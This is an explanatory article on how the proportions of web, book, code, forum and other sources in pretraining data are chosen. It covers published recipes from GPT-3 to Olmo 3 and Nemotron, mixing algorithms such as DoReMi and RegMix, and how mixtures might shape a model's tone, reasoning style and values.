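# How the mix of sources in pretraining data shapes a language model's reasoning style, tone and values

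## What domain weights are and what they might change

Developers train large language models on text from several kinds of source, including web pages, books, computer code, online forums, scientific papers and records of dialogue, and they choose the proportion of each. Most published research on these proportions is about which mix gives the lowest prediction error or the best scores on tests of knowledge and skill. The proportions might also affect how a model reasons, how it sounds and which positions it takes, but the evidence on that question is thinner and harder to interpret.

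The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually follows, so a confident wrong guess produces a high loss and a confident right one produces almost none. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this step over hundreds of billions of tokens, or trillions in more recent models. The procedure doesn't mark any text as better than another, so a kind of text gains influence mainly by appearing more often.

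A *domain* is a group of training documents that a developer treats as one source or kind, such as books, code or forums. Its *domain weight* is the share of training tokens that come from it, and the full set of weights, which sum to one, is the *mixture*. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, write the mixture as a list of non-negative numbers k₁, …, kₙ and the training text as the corresponding weighted average of the domains. It follows that the loss is a weighted average too:

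L = k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + kₙLₙ

where Lᵢ is the model's average loss on domain i. Doubling a domain's weight doubles how much errors on that domain count. Under proportional sampling, a common default, each weight equals the domain's share of the available text. Developers *upweight* a domain when they give it more than that share. An *epoch* is one full pass through a domain's text, and training often passes through a small upweighted domain several times. Since the weights sum to one, raising any of them lowers at least one other, and an experiment that adds code to a fixed training budget also takes something away.

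### GPT-3 as a worked example

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and listed the size, weight and number of epochs for each of its five training sources. The largest was a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The others were WebText2, a set of pages OpenAI collected by scraping links; Books1 and Books2, two internet-based collections of books; and English-language Wikipedia. The five sources held 499 billion tokens in total, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 300 billion tokens.

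Wikipedia, for example, has 3 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 499 billion available, but its weight is 3%, five times that share. At that weight, 9 billion of the 300 billion training tokens come from Wikipedia, enough to go through it three times. The same calculation works for the other rows.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Domain weight | Weight ÷ share | Passes, from the weights | Passes, as published |
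|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Common Crawl makes up about 82% of the available text but only 60% of training, and more than half of it is never used. Sampling in proportion to size would have covered 60% of every source, so a source's text repeats only if its share of training is more than about 1.7 times its share of the text. The published weights sum to 101%, presumably because of rounding, which can also explain the difference between the two figures for Wikipedia. Rounding cannot explain the difference for WebText2, because even the most favourable rounding gives 3.3 passes and the published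 figure is 2.9. One of the published numbers is probably wrong, but either way WebText2 supplied around a fifth of training from less than 4% of the text.

GPT-3's developers had found lightly filtered Common Crawl to be of lower quality than curated collections, so they sampled more often from the sources they considered better. They accepted "a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data". Overfitting is the tendency to learn particular passages at the expense of general patterns. Brown and colleagues reported no comparison with other weights to support their choice. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models to test such choices. Their paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, lists GPT-3 among the models whose developers recorded which procedures they used but rarely why. The reason GPT-3's developers gave did not involve tone or opinions,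 so any effect on them was a by-product.

The ratios also depend on how the domains are defined. Longpre and colleagues count Common Crawl and WebText2 together as web text, which makes GPT-3's mixture 82% web, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Web text made up 86% of the available data. By this grouping, OpenAI hardly changed the web's share, although it greatly changed which web pages the model saw.

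How domains are defined matters more when nearly all the text comes from one crawl. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections, which reflect a page's style, intent and venue. The two labels were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means that one label carries no information about the other. Automatic clusters of the same documents matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13). Format seems more likely than topic to affect tone and reasoning style, since it concerns how people write. A developer who balances only topics could change the mix of formats without noticing.

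### Indirect changes to the weights

Filtering determines much of a mixture before anyone sets the weights. Brown and colleagues first cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and their web books from raw Common Crawl, and kept a document whenever a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeded one minus its score. With their chosen setting, they always kept documents with a perfect score, but kept only about 42% of those scoring 0.9, about 2.6% of those scoring 0.5, and about one in 500 of those scoring zero. The 60% of training that came from Common Crawl was therefore web text that already resembled the curated sources. They did report a check for this filtering step, which found lower loss on a range of other text samples.

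A quality filter scores documents one at a time, but it also changes the mix of topics and formats, because some score higher on average than others. Wettig and colleagues measured this change for two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. Both raise the shares of politics, health, science and history, along with tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. DCLM-fasttext keeps more entertainment, games, comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu does.

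To measure how much the shares alone contributed, they built datasets with the same shares of topics and formats as each filter's output, but with documents picked at random within each domain, and trained one-billion-parameter models on them. These datasets recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. FineWeb-Edu's gain thus comes largely from implicitly changing the domain weights, while most of DCLM-fasttext's comes from selecting documents within each domain. A table of domain weights would not record this selection, which may change the model more than the weights do, since models trained on filtered text predicted ordinary held-out web text clearly worse than models trained on the randomly picked documents.

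Filters can also reduce the amount of technical text. In the Pile, a public collection from 22 sources, Longpre and colleagues found that biomedical papers, code and academic writing scored low on the quality classifier that Google used for its PaLM model. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar loss to simple rules. One common rule discards pages with a low ratio of alphabetic characters, which removes garbled pages but also pages full of formulas. With the usual thresholds, such rules kept 32.6% of 39.1 billion documents. After the team dropped or loosened eight rules and let mathematics, science and code skip this stage, 87.3% survived. That difference includes pages of every kind, so it does not measure the loss of technical text. The team's next filter also removed about a third of what the looser rules had let through.

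Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly identical documents, can also remove specialised documents that aren't copies. Li and colleagues point out that these documents share so much vocabulary that a fixed similarity threshold can treat them as duplicates. Even before deduplication, people choose which sources to collect. GPT-3's developers thank the people who upvoted WebText's content in the paper's acknowledgements, and the Pile's compilers left out some sources as too toxic or explicit. Omitted sources have a weight of zero, but tables of domain weights don't list them.

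### The three stages of training

Developers train most current models in three stages. They first pretrain the model on the broad mixture. *Midtraining*, a late stage of pretraining, then uses a smaller, more selected mixture. These two stages produce a *base model*, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant using example answers, preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion.

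The middle stage, midtraining, is the least clearly defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes defining it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than the first and longer than the second, with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text but still some general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) says the term reportedly came from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, falls quickly to near zero in this phase.

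A model may therefore be trained on two or more mixtures in succession, and a single table of weights may describe only the first. Midtraining can also include instruction-formatted text, so a base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like writing. This makes it harder to attribute the model's tone and style to the open web.

### Reasoning style, tone and values

A *disposition* is a tendency in how a model behaves, as distinct from what it can do. For example, a model may be able to solve an equation either in prose or by writing a short program. Its disposition is the method it tends to use when nobody specifies one.

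*Reasoning style* is the way a model works through a problem. It includes whether the model answers at once or in steps, whether it writes those steps in prose, equations or code, and whether it checks its results or goes back to correct them. Researchers collect worked answers and count these features by hand or with another model. However, the written steps are generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

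*Tone* is manner of wording, such as polite or rude, formal or casual, hedged or blunt. A common automatic measure is the *toxicity score*, a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be rude, insulting or hateful. Longpre and colleagues gave their models prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, then used Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, to find what fraction of the continuations scored high. Perspective was trained on people's ratings of online comments, so it reflects those raters' norms, and it labels some neutral text as toxic. Books score as the most toxic domain in the Pile but also score high on quality, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to strong language and erotic subjects in otherwise well-edited prose. Other studies of tone measure features such as sentence length or the number of hedges, which can depend as much on a text's subject as on its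 tone.

*Values* are the positions a model takes on what is good, right or preferable. The simplest test is a multiple-choice question about a stance. A base model only continues text, so researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, as Brown and colleagues did for multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The result can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Trait questionnaires, such as personality inventories, combine many such questions into a score. Psychologists validated them on people, and answers to the items may not correlate in the same way in a model. In scenario tests, the model chooses an action in a described situation, often one in which an instruction conflicts with somebody's interests. The test's designers decide which option counts as bad, and the model's choice may be a poor predictor of what it does in a real task.

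### What a weight could change

Suppose a developer doubles the weight of forum text and the finished assistant turns out ruder. The model may only have learned more insults and more of the settings in which people use them. Its default behaviour may have changed, so that rude continuations are now likely even when the prompt does not call for them. Or the base model may have been about as polite as before, but the extra forum text made it harder to change through post-training.

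Longpre and colleagues separately measure how well a model recognises toxic text, which is closer to knowledge, and how often it produces such text, which is closer to default behaviour. Before the recognition tests, they train each model further on labelled examples, so those scores show only differences that remain after the extra training. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mixture heavy in narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training, and that more conversational text may give that training a better start. They present this as plausible but cite no experiment.

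Most people use models only after post-training, so a difference between two base models matters to them to the extent that it survives that stage. But a test of the finished assistants alone cannot show whether a difference between them came from the pretraining mixture or from post-training.

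## What developers have published about their mixtures

The report a developer releases with a language model is usually the main public record of its training data. Some reports include a full table of domain weights, others name the sources without numbers, and many do neither. Few developers explain why they chose their weights, and those who do mostly discuss benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge or skill.

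### Recipes from 2021 to 2024

Google gave conversation a large share of its early pretraining mixtures. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, put 28% of the weight on social media conversations. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that dialogue from public forums made up half of the pretraining text for LaMDA, a model Google built for dialogue. PaLM, a general-purpose model Google introduced in 2022, also had 50% conversation, along with 13% books, according to *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), a study of PaLM's ability to translate. By contrast, for Meta's first LLaMA models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, took 82% of the training text from the web and 2% from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Meta's later report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), no longer breaks down the mixture by source.

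| Model | Web pages | Conversation and forums | Books | Wikipedia | Code | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM (2021) | 42% | 30% | 20% | 6% | none listed | news 2% |
| LaMDA (2022) | 25% | 50% | none listed | 12.5% | 12.5% | |
| PaLM (2022) | 27% | 50% | 13% | 4% | 5% | news 1% |
| LLaMA (2023) | 82% | 2% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | arXiv papers 2.5% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | not given | not given | not given | not given | 17% | general knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, multilingual 8% |

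Longpre and colleagues published a similar table covering the first four models. PaLM's code share here comes from that table, and PaLM's news share is the remainder. Their numbers differ slightly from the original reports. For instance, they put GLaM's web share at 46%, which matches the sum of its web pages, forums and news, whereas the table above counts forums as conversation.

The same column heading can also cover different kinds of text. LaMDA's "code" comes from programming sites such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages, so much of it is probably prose explanations of code, while LLaMA's comes from GitHub repositories. LLaMA's training data surely included more than 2% conversation, because web crawls include forum pages and comment sections that its developers did not count separately.

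A source can have a large weight even when the developer has reduced its share. Books received 20% of GLaM's training weight but made up 24% of the available text. Du and colleagues cut news from 40% of the available text to 2% of training. They raised conversations from 11% to 28%, and web pages that had passed a quality classifier from 9% to 42%. They based the weights on how each component performed in a smaller model, and they also wanted to avoid over-sampling small sources such as Wikipedia, which still received about 30 times its share of the available text.

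A source's overall share can also hide differences between languages. The token counts in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* show that social media supplied half of PaLM's English text and 68% of its text in other languages. Books supplied 17% of the English text and 0.24% of the text in other languages, so any effect books had on how PaLM wrote came almost entirely through English.

### From named sources to topics and quality grades

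Llama 3's categories describe what a text is about, so they don't show how much of the training data came from books or forums. Meta trained a classifier to sort web pages by the type of information they contain, then reduced the types it considered over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. That category probably includes many reviews and fan pages, which have a more personal voice than reference text, so reducing it may have affected tone as well as subject matter, though Meta mentions only the over-representation.

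The Allen Institute for AI has published a much more detailed recipe for Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data anyone can download. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe sorting the web text into 24 topics and splitting each topic into 20 grades of quality, which gave them 480 groups to weight. To choose the topic weights, they trained many *proxy models*, small models that help predict which mixture will suit a larger one. They picked the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. In that mixture, "Science, Math, and Technology" and "Software Development" have a far larger share than they do on the web.

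Ettinger and colleagues used the topic labels of Wettig and colleagues but not their format labels, so the mix of formats could shift unnoticed. The quality scores may matter more for tone. Within each topic, the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. The positive examples used to train the scoring classifier came from four collections. Three consist largely of conversations with chatbots, and the fourth, ELI5, comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The web pages repeated most often in Olmo 3's training data are therefore those that most resemble a chatbot's answer or a patient explanation. Ettinger and colleagues chose this method because it improved performance when good text was scarce. It may also have favoured an explanatory, helpful voice, but benchmark scores don't measure that effect.

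NVIDIA also weights the training data for its open Nemotron models partly by quality. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company divides the training text into fifteen categories, five of which are grades of web text. Two of those five are synthetic text, which a language model generated from web pages. NVIDIA gives similar weights to sources of similar estimated quality and more weight to those it rates higher. It stated this rule earlier in *Nemotron-H* (2025) and reused the Nano mixture for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

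LaMDA's recipe shows that half of its text was forum dialogue. Nemotron's recipe gives no separate figure for forum text, because its "Crawl++" category combines Reddit with OpenWebText and BigScience. Its graded web data may contain more forum text.

### Code, mathematics and reasoning text late in training

Developers of recent models also change the mixture during training. Olmo 3's base model trained on up to 5.93 trillion tokens, then on a midtraining mixture of 100 billion. The table below groups the published sources by kind.

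| Kind of text | Pretraining | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, including arXiv papers | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | none listed |
| Question-and-answer text | none listed | 13.9% |
| Thinking traces | none listed | 8.3% |
| Instructions with answers | none listed | 6.1% |

The pretraining mixture already favours technical text. Training went through the available code about three times and the mathematical web pages about four and a half times, but it used only about two-thirds of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text. GPT-3's developers, by comparison, gave Wikipedia five times its share of the available text.

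More than half of the midtraining text is synthetic. For example, Ettinger and colleagues took thinking traces, which are long solutions that show a model's reasoning, from several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. These traces total about 8.3 billion tokens, or 0.14% of all the text the base model had been trained on by the end of midtraining. Their influence may be larger than that figure implies, since they come last and make up a twelfth of the text at that point, but a single table covering all of training would make them look negligible.

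Source names have also become less informative about style. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining text comes from a dataset called "Reddit to Flashcards". The developers selected academic discussion boards on Reddit and had GPT-4o mini turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. The facts and topics come from a forum, but most of the forum's tone is presumably gone, so a study that counted this text as forum writing would misclassify it.

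Ettinger and colleagues hold back small sources because they would have little effect among trillions of tokens. They also hold back text formatted as tasks, because it changes benchmark scores so much that it would interfere with comparisons of other sources. NVIDIA cites a trial reported in *Nemotron-H*, in which an eight-billion-parameter model did 3.4% better when its training data came in phases than when it came in random order.

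NVIDIA has varied how much and how late it changes the data mixture during pretraining. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a run of 15 trillion tokens in which English Common Crawl text fell from 59% of the mixture in the first phase to 31% in the second. NVIDIA switched Nemotron 3 Nano to mainly high-quality sources 94% of the way through pretraining. It switched the much larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) after about 75% of its 20 trillion tokens, and web text fell from about 49% to about 38%.

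### How developers decide

Developers now make many of these choices by running small trials. To test a source for midtraining, the Olmo team took a partly trained model and continued training it on 10 billion tokens, half from the candidate source and half from the web, while lowering the learning rate. They compared the result with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they ran 80 of these trials on 25 sources. They then ran full trials of 100 billion tokens with the promising sources, and tested the resulting models before and after some assistant training.

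The team also tried two deliberately lopsided mixtures. One had extra mathematics, code and thinking traces but no question-and-answer or instruction text. It scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 57.3 for the final mixture, but 65.9 on questions with free-text answers, against 73.1. The opposite mixture, without mathematics, code or traces, scored 27.5 on mathematics and hardly gained elsewhere. Ettinger and colleagues considered their final mixture a healthy balance. The trials measured the trade-off, but the team still had to judge how much general knowledge to give up for better mathematics.

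NVIDIA gives similar reasons in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. In a trial on a smaller model, it added legal text to the last 100 billion tokens of training, and the average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Synthetic questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9. NVIDIA says it kept the test portions out of the process, but text written to match a benchmark's structure and answer format can raise a score partly by making the format familiar.

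*OLMoE* (2024), which describes an earlier model from the Olmo project, reports trials of adding Reddit text and FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. The additions brought no consistent improvement, and the developers wrote that they had no strong intuition about why. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the text collection behind earlier Olmo models, reports small trials of several mixtures. Models trained on these mixtures predicted web text about equally well. Leaving out code made them worse at predicting code, and doubling papers and reference works made them better at predicting academic papers. *Dolma* also describes it as common practice to give extra weight to such knowledge-rich documents.

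Developers chose many of their other sources because earlier developers had used them. Touvron and colleagues mostly reused sources from earlier models, limited to those that were public, to train LLaMA. PaLM's corpus also drew on data from LaMDA and GLaM, as *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) notes. Others then followed LLaMA's recipe. *RedPajama* (2024) includes an open reproduction of it, and Olmo 3's arXiv papers come from that reproduction through another dataset.

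Developers now also copy late-stage mixtures. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Instella-MoE's midtraining used three versions of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mixture, which differ only in a few science and reasoning sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a late phase that relies heavily on NVIDIA's datasets and includes 381 billion tokens of mathematics formatted as instructions and answers, but only 88 billion of general instructions. Models from separate organisations can therefore share much of their reasoning text, so a similarity between them is weaker evidence of a general effect than if their developers had chosen their data independently.

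### Tone and values as reasons

None of these reports describes a developer weighting a source to give a model a particular tone or set of values. The closest case is LaMDA, whose data composition Google chose to achieve "a more robust performance on dialog tasks" while keeping other abilities such as writing code. Good dialogue depends partly on tone, but Google's goal was still performance. It left the effect of the composition on other language tasks to future work.

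NVIDIA added explicitly moral text to the training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The company had already released multiple-choice questions about moral situations, built from two research datasets of everyday norms and actions. It took a subset of these questions and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models write out reasoning for the answers. The Nemotron report lists moral scenarios and factual recall among the capabilities that the new data should improve. "Moral scenarios" is also the name of a subject in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, so NVIDIA may simply have wanted a better score on it. The report compares results with and without the legal and factual data but doesn't do this for the moral questions. If these examples influence the model's moral judgements, part of that influence comes from Alibaba's finished assistant.

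Developers have chosen text for its reasoning style. Ettinger and colleagues created a dataset around seven habits of thought, including evaluating one's own work, working backwards from a goal and backtracking after a mistake. They cite research suggesting that base models with such habits may improve more during reinforcement learning. They judged the dataset by test scores, which in one trial rose by about 14 points on a mathematics test and by 14 and 20 points on two coding tests. These scores don't measure how often the model backtracks, or whether it does so outside mathematics and code.

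### Why developers wanted books

Developers explain little in their reports about why they give books the weight they do, even when that weight is large. Two June 2025 rulings by federal judges in California contain more explanation. Both came in lawsuits that authors had brought over the use of their books in training.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that customers wanted Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to write as accurately and compellingly as the authors suing the company. He concluded that well-written books were the best training material because they had organised facts, engaging stories and good prose. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria described books as especially valuable because their text is high-quality and helps a model work with longer passages.

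Alsup's account is the clearest statement here that a developer valued a source for how it is written. But it is limited evidence about mixtures because it is a judge's summary of a court record, in a case where the usefulness of the books was relevant to the legal question. It also gives no domain weight for books and no comparison with a model trained on fewer of them.

"Books" can also mean quite different texts. The 4.5% of LLaMA's mixture that was books came from Project Gutenberg, which offers public-domain works, and Books3, a collection of book texts within the Pile. Training made a little more than two passes through this text. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) counts fan fiction as books, with a weight of 0.18% and four passes. Olmo 3's pretraining has no separate source of trade books or novels. Its developers relied on academic PDFs to teach the model to handle long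 passages, one of the uses Chhabria attributed to books. These PDFs are written in scholarly prose and contain far less dialogue and narrative than books do.

### What closed developers disclose

Companies that keep their models closed publish much less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude 4, both from 2025, list general kinds of data, such as public web text, data from third parties and data from users, but not their proportions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes proprietary models as the least transparent group. It also warns that open weights do not imply open data, since a developer can release a model's weights (its learned parameters) while withholding the training text. For example, *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google did not publish exact data proportions for Gemma 2, nor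 did Alibaba for Qwen2.5.

Two new sets of disclosure rules apply to training data, but neither requires developers to report the share of training that each source received. The European Commission's template for summaries of training content, published in July 2025 under the EU's AI Act, covers the overall amount of data in broad ranges, the names of large public datasets and a list of the websites that supplied the most scraped content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a summary of the datasets that includes their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and how the data serve the system's purpose.

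A list of sources can mislead readers if it leaves out each source's share of the mixture. GLaM and PaLM were both trained on web pages, social media conversations, books, Wikipedia and news, but conversations made up 28% of GLaM's mixture by weight and 50% of PaLM's.

Outsiders have few ways to check the proportions that developers do publish. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) presents one method based on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. A common type of tokenizer is built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols, so the order of the merges reflects the text used to build it. For LLaMA, the method confirmed the published languages but produced a very different division between domains from the published one. The published recipe could still be accurate, because Meta may have built the tokenizer from a different sample of text. Olmo 3 is easier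 to check because its data are public.

Even an accurate recipe shows only what a developer intended and what the model was trained on, not how the weight given to each source affected the model. The largest LLaMA model scored a few points below PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suggested that books might be the reason, since LLaMA was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the competing models used up to two terabytes of books. But the models also differed in their web text and their share of code, and PaLM was about eight times larger. Attributing a difference in tone between LLaMA and PaLM to social media would raise the same problem. To isolate the effect of a source, researchers have to train models that differ only in how much of that source is in their training data.

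## Algorithms that choose the mixture, and what they optimise

Researchers who design mixing algorithms want to calculate the weight of each data source rather than set it by hand. They cannot search for the best mixture directly, because every candidate would need its own full-sized model. So they train sets of small models, sometimes hundreds at a time, that differ only in their data, and record each model's loss or benchmark scores. The algorithm uses these results to choose the mixture for a large model.

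### DoReMi

The best-known of these algorithms is DoReMi, short for Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023). It first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way on default domain weights. It then trains a proxy model of the same size, adjusting the weights during training to favour domains where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's. Finally, it discards the proxy, averages the weights over all the steps of that run, and uses the averages to draw a new training set for the large model.

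The gap between the two losses is the *excess loss*. Raw loss would be a poor guide, since some text, such as a list of random digits, stays hard to predict however long a model trains on it. Subtracting the reference model's loss leaves a rough estimate of what a model of this size could still learn. When Xie and colleagues favoured the domains with the highest raw loss instead, a 280-million-parameter model did worse in all 22 domains of the Pile than one trained on the default domain weights. Favouring the domains where the reference model had the lowest loss was worse still.

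The objective is

min over θ, max over k, of Σᵢ kᵢ (Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref))

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters, Lᵢ(θ) for its average loss on domain i, and Lᵢ(ref) for the reference model's loss on the same domain. For any given proxy, the sum is largest when all the weight sits on the domain with the highest excess loss. The maximum therefore picks out the worst domain, and training lowers the loss there. In practice the weights move gradually. After each batch of text, the algorithm computes the excess loss λᵢ for every domain and multiplies:

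kᵢ ← kᵢ exp(ηλᵢ) / Σⱼ kⱼ exp(ηλⱼ)

Here η is the step size, which Xie and colleagues set to 1, and the division makes the new weights sum to one.

Suppose three domains start with weights of one third each and have excess losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The exponentials of these losses are 1.350, 1.105 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would reach 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. In a real run, the proxy trains more on the first domain as its weight rises, which should shrink that domain's excess loss before the weights become so uneven.

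The algorithm also mixes 0.1% of a uniform distribution into the weights so that none reaches zero, which changes each weight in this example by less than 0.0001. It computes excess loss token by token and counts negative values as zero. A domain can therefore gain weight even if the proxy does better on it than the reference model on average, because only the tokens on which the proxy does worse add to the domain's excess loss.

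Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, using reference and proxy models of 280 million parameters to set the weights for a model of 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The models were tested on four sets of factual or reading questions and on predicting the last word of a passage. The large model's average accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the Pile's default weights. The large model reached the default model's final accuracy within 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

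The new weights moved most of the mixture to general web text. Xie and colleagues also ran the algorithm with a one-billion-parameter proxy and got a quite different result.

| Source | Default weight | DoReMi, 280M proxy | DoReMi, 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| Other web pages (OpenWebText2) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
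| Books (three collections) | 9.2% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| Biomedical papers | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| arXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Nine other sources | 14.0% | 5.7% | 7.4% |

Turning one of the two mixtures into the other would mean moving 57% of the total weight, although Xie and colleagues describe them as similar apart from which web source has the largest weight. The share of books fell by more than half with the smaller proxy and rose slightly with the larger one. Both mixtures gave the 8-billion-parameter model a lower loss than the default weights on all 22 domains, although the smaller proxy's mixture did better. If books affect a model's tone, the size of the proxy may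 have changed the tone too, as a side effect.

Surprisingly, the loss fell even on domains that had lost weight. On arXiv papers it fell from 1.64 to 1.38, although their share of the training data was less than a twentieth of the original. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text. On very unpredictable text, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly, which an untrained model already does. The weight saved goes to text in between, and some of what the model learns there carries over to the domains that lost weight.

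They illustrate this with three imaginary domains that share three possible tokens. In one domain the same token always appears, in another the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and in the third all three tokens are equally likely. An estimator that starts from equal probabilities is already right about the third domain, and samples from it only add noise. Moving all of those samples to the other two domains lowers the error in all three domains.

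A lower loss on a domain is therefore no sign that the model will write more like it. The loss on scientific papers, for example, measures how well a model continues a paper, not how often it writes in that style when the prompt leaves the style open.

The reference model also influences the result. On the text collection behind GLaM, Xie and colleagues started from equal weights and repeated the procedure, training each new reference model on the previous round's weights. Between the first and second rounds, conversations rose from 10% to 22% and forums fell from 16% to 4%. A third round barely changed the weights. Although the algorithm uses only loss, the result resembles the weights Google had tuned on benchmarks, which were 27% conversations and 2% forums. Models trained on the two mixtures had similar accuracy.

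### Predicting loss from the weights

DoReMi depends on one long run of a proxy model. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, train many tiny models instead and treat the choice of mixture as a regression problem. In their main experiment they gave each of 512 models its own random mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. Each model had one million parameters and trained on one billion tokens. They then fitted a function that predicts a target value y from the weights. The simplest version is linear:

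y = w₀ + w₁k₁ + … + wₙkₙ + ε

where the w's are fitted coefficients and ε is the error. A linear function is an awkward tool for choosing a mixture. When the weights must sum to one, its lowest value always lies at a corner, where a single domain receives everything. Liu and colleagues chose their mixture with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees and can represent a domain that helps only up to a point. Scoring a million simulated mixtures takes it less than ten seconds of processor time. They averaged the 100 best and trained a model of one billion parameters on the result.

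RegMix picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on Pile-CC, a set of web pages. It uses Pile-CC because, across 64 one-billion-parameter models, loss on that set tracked benchmark scores more closely than loss on Wikipedia did. Under this objective, books or philosophy papers get weight only to the extent that they help a model predict web pages.

The model trained on RegMix's mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 46.8 for DoReMi's weights and 45.1 for the Pile's own. Training on Pile-CC alone also gave 46.8, so web text alone accounted for most of the gain over the Pile's weights. The comparison may understate DoReMi's performance, because Liu and colleagues rescaled its published weights to fit 17 domains instead of running it again. But RegMix found its mixture with only about a tenth of DoReMi's computation.

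Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, report that loss follows a predictable function of the weights. For domain i they use

Lᵢ(k) = cᵢ + aᵢ exp(tᵢ₁k₁ + … + tᵢₙkₙ)

The constant cᵢ is a floor that no mixture can lower, and aᵢ scales the part of the loss that depends on the mixture. Each tᵢⱼ describes how domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means more of j lowers it. Suppose that for books the floor is 2, the scale is 1.5, the effect of books on their own loss is −2, and other domains have no effect. Raising books from 0% to 10% of the mixture then lowers the loss on books by 0.27, while going from 50% to 60% lowers it by only 0.10. Because of these diminishing returns, a mixture of several domains, rather than a single domain, can give the lowest average loss. A developer fits the constants to small training runs, using more runs than there are domains,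 and then searches for the weights with the lowest predicted loss.

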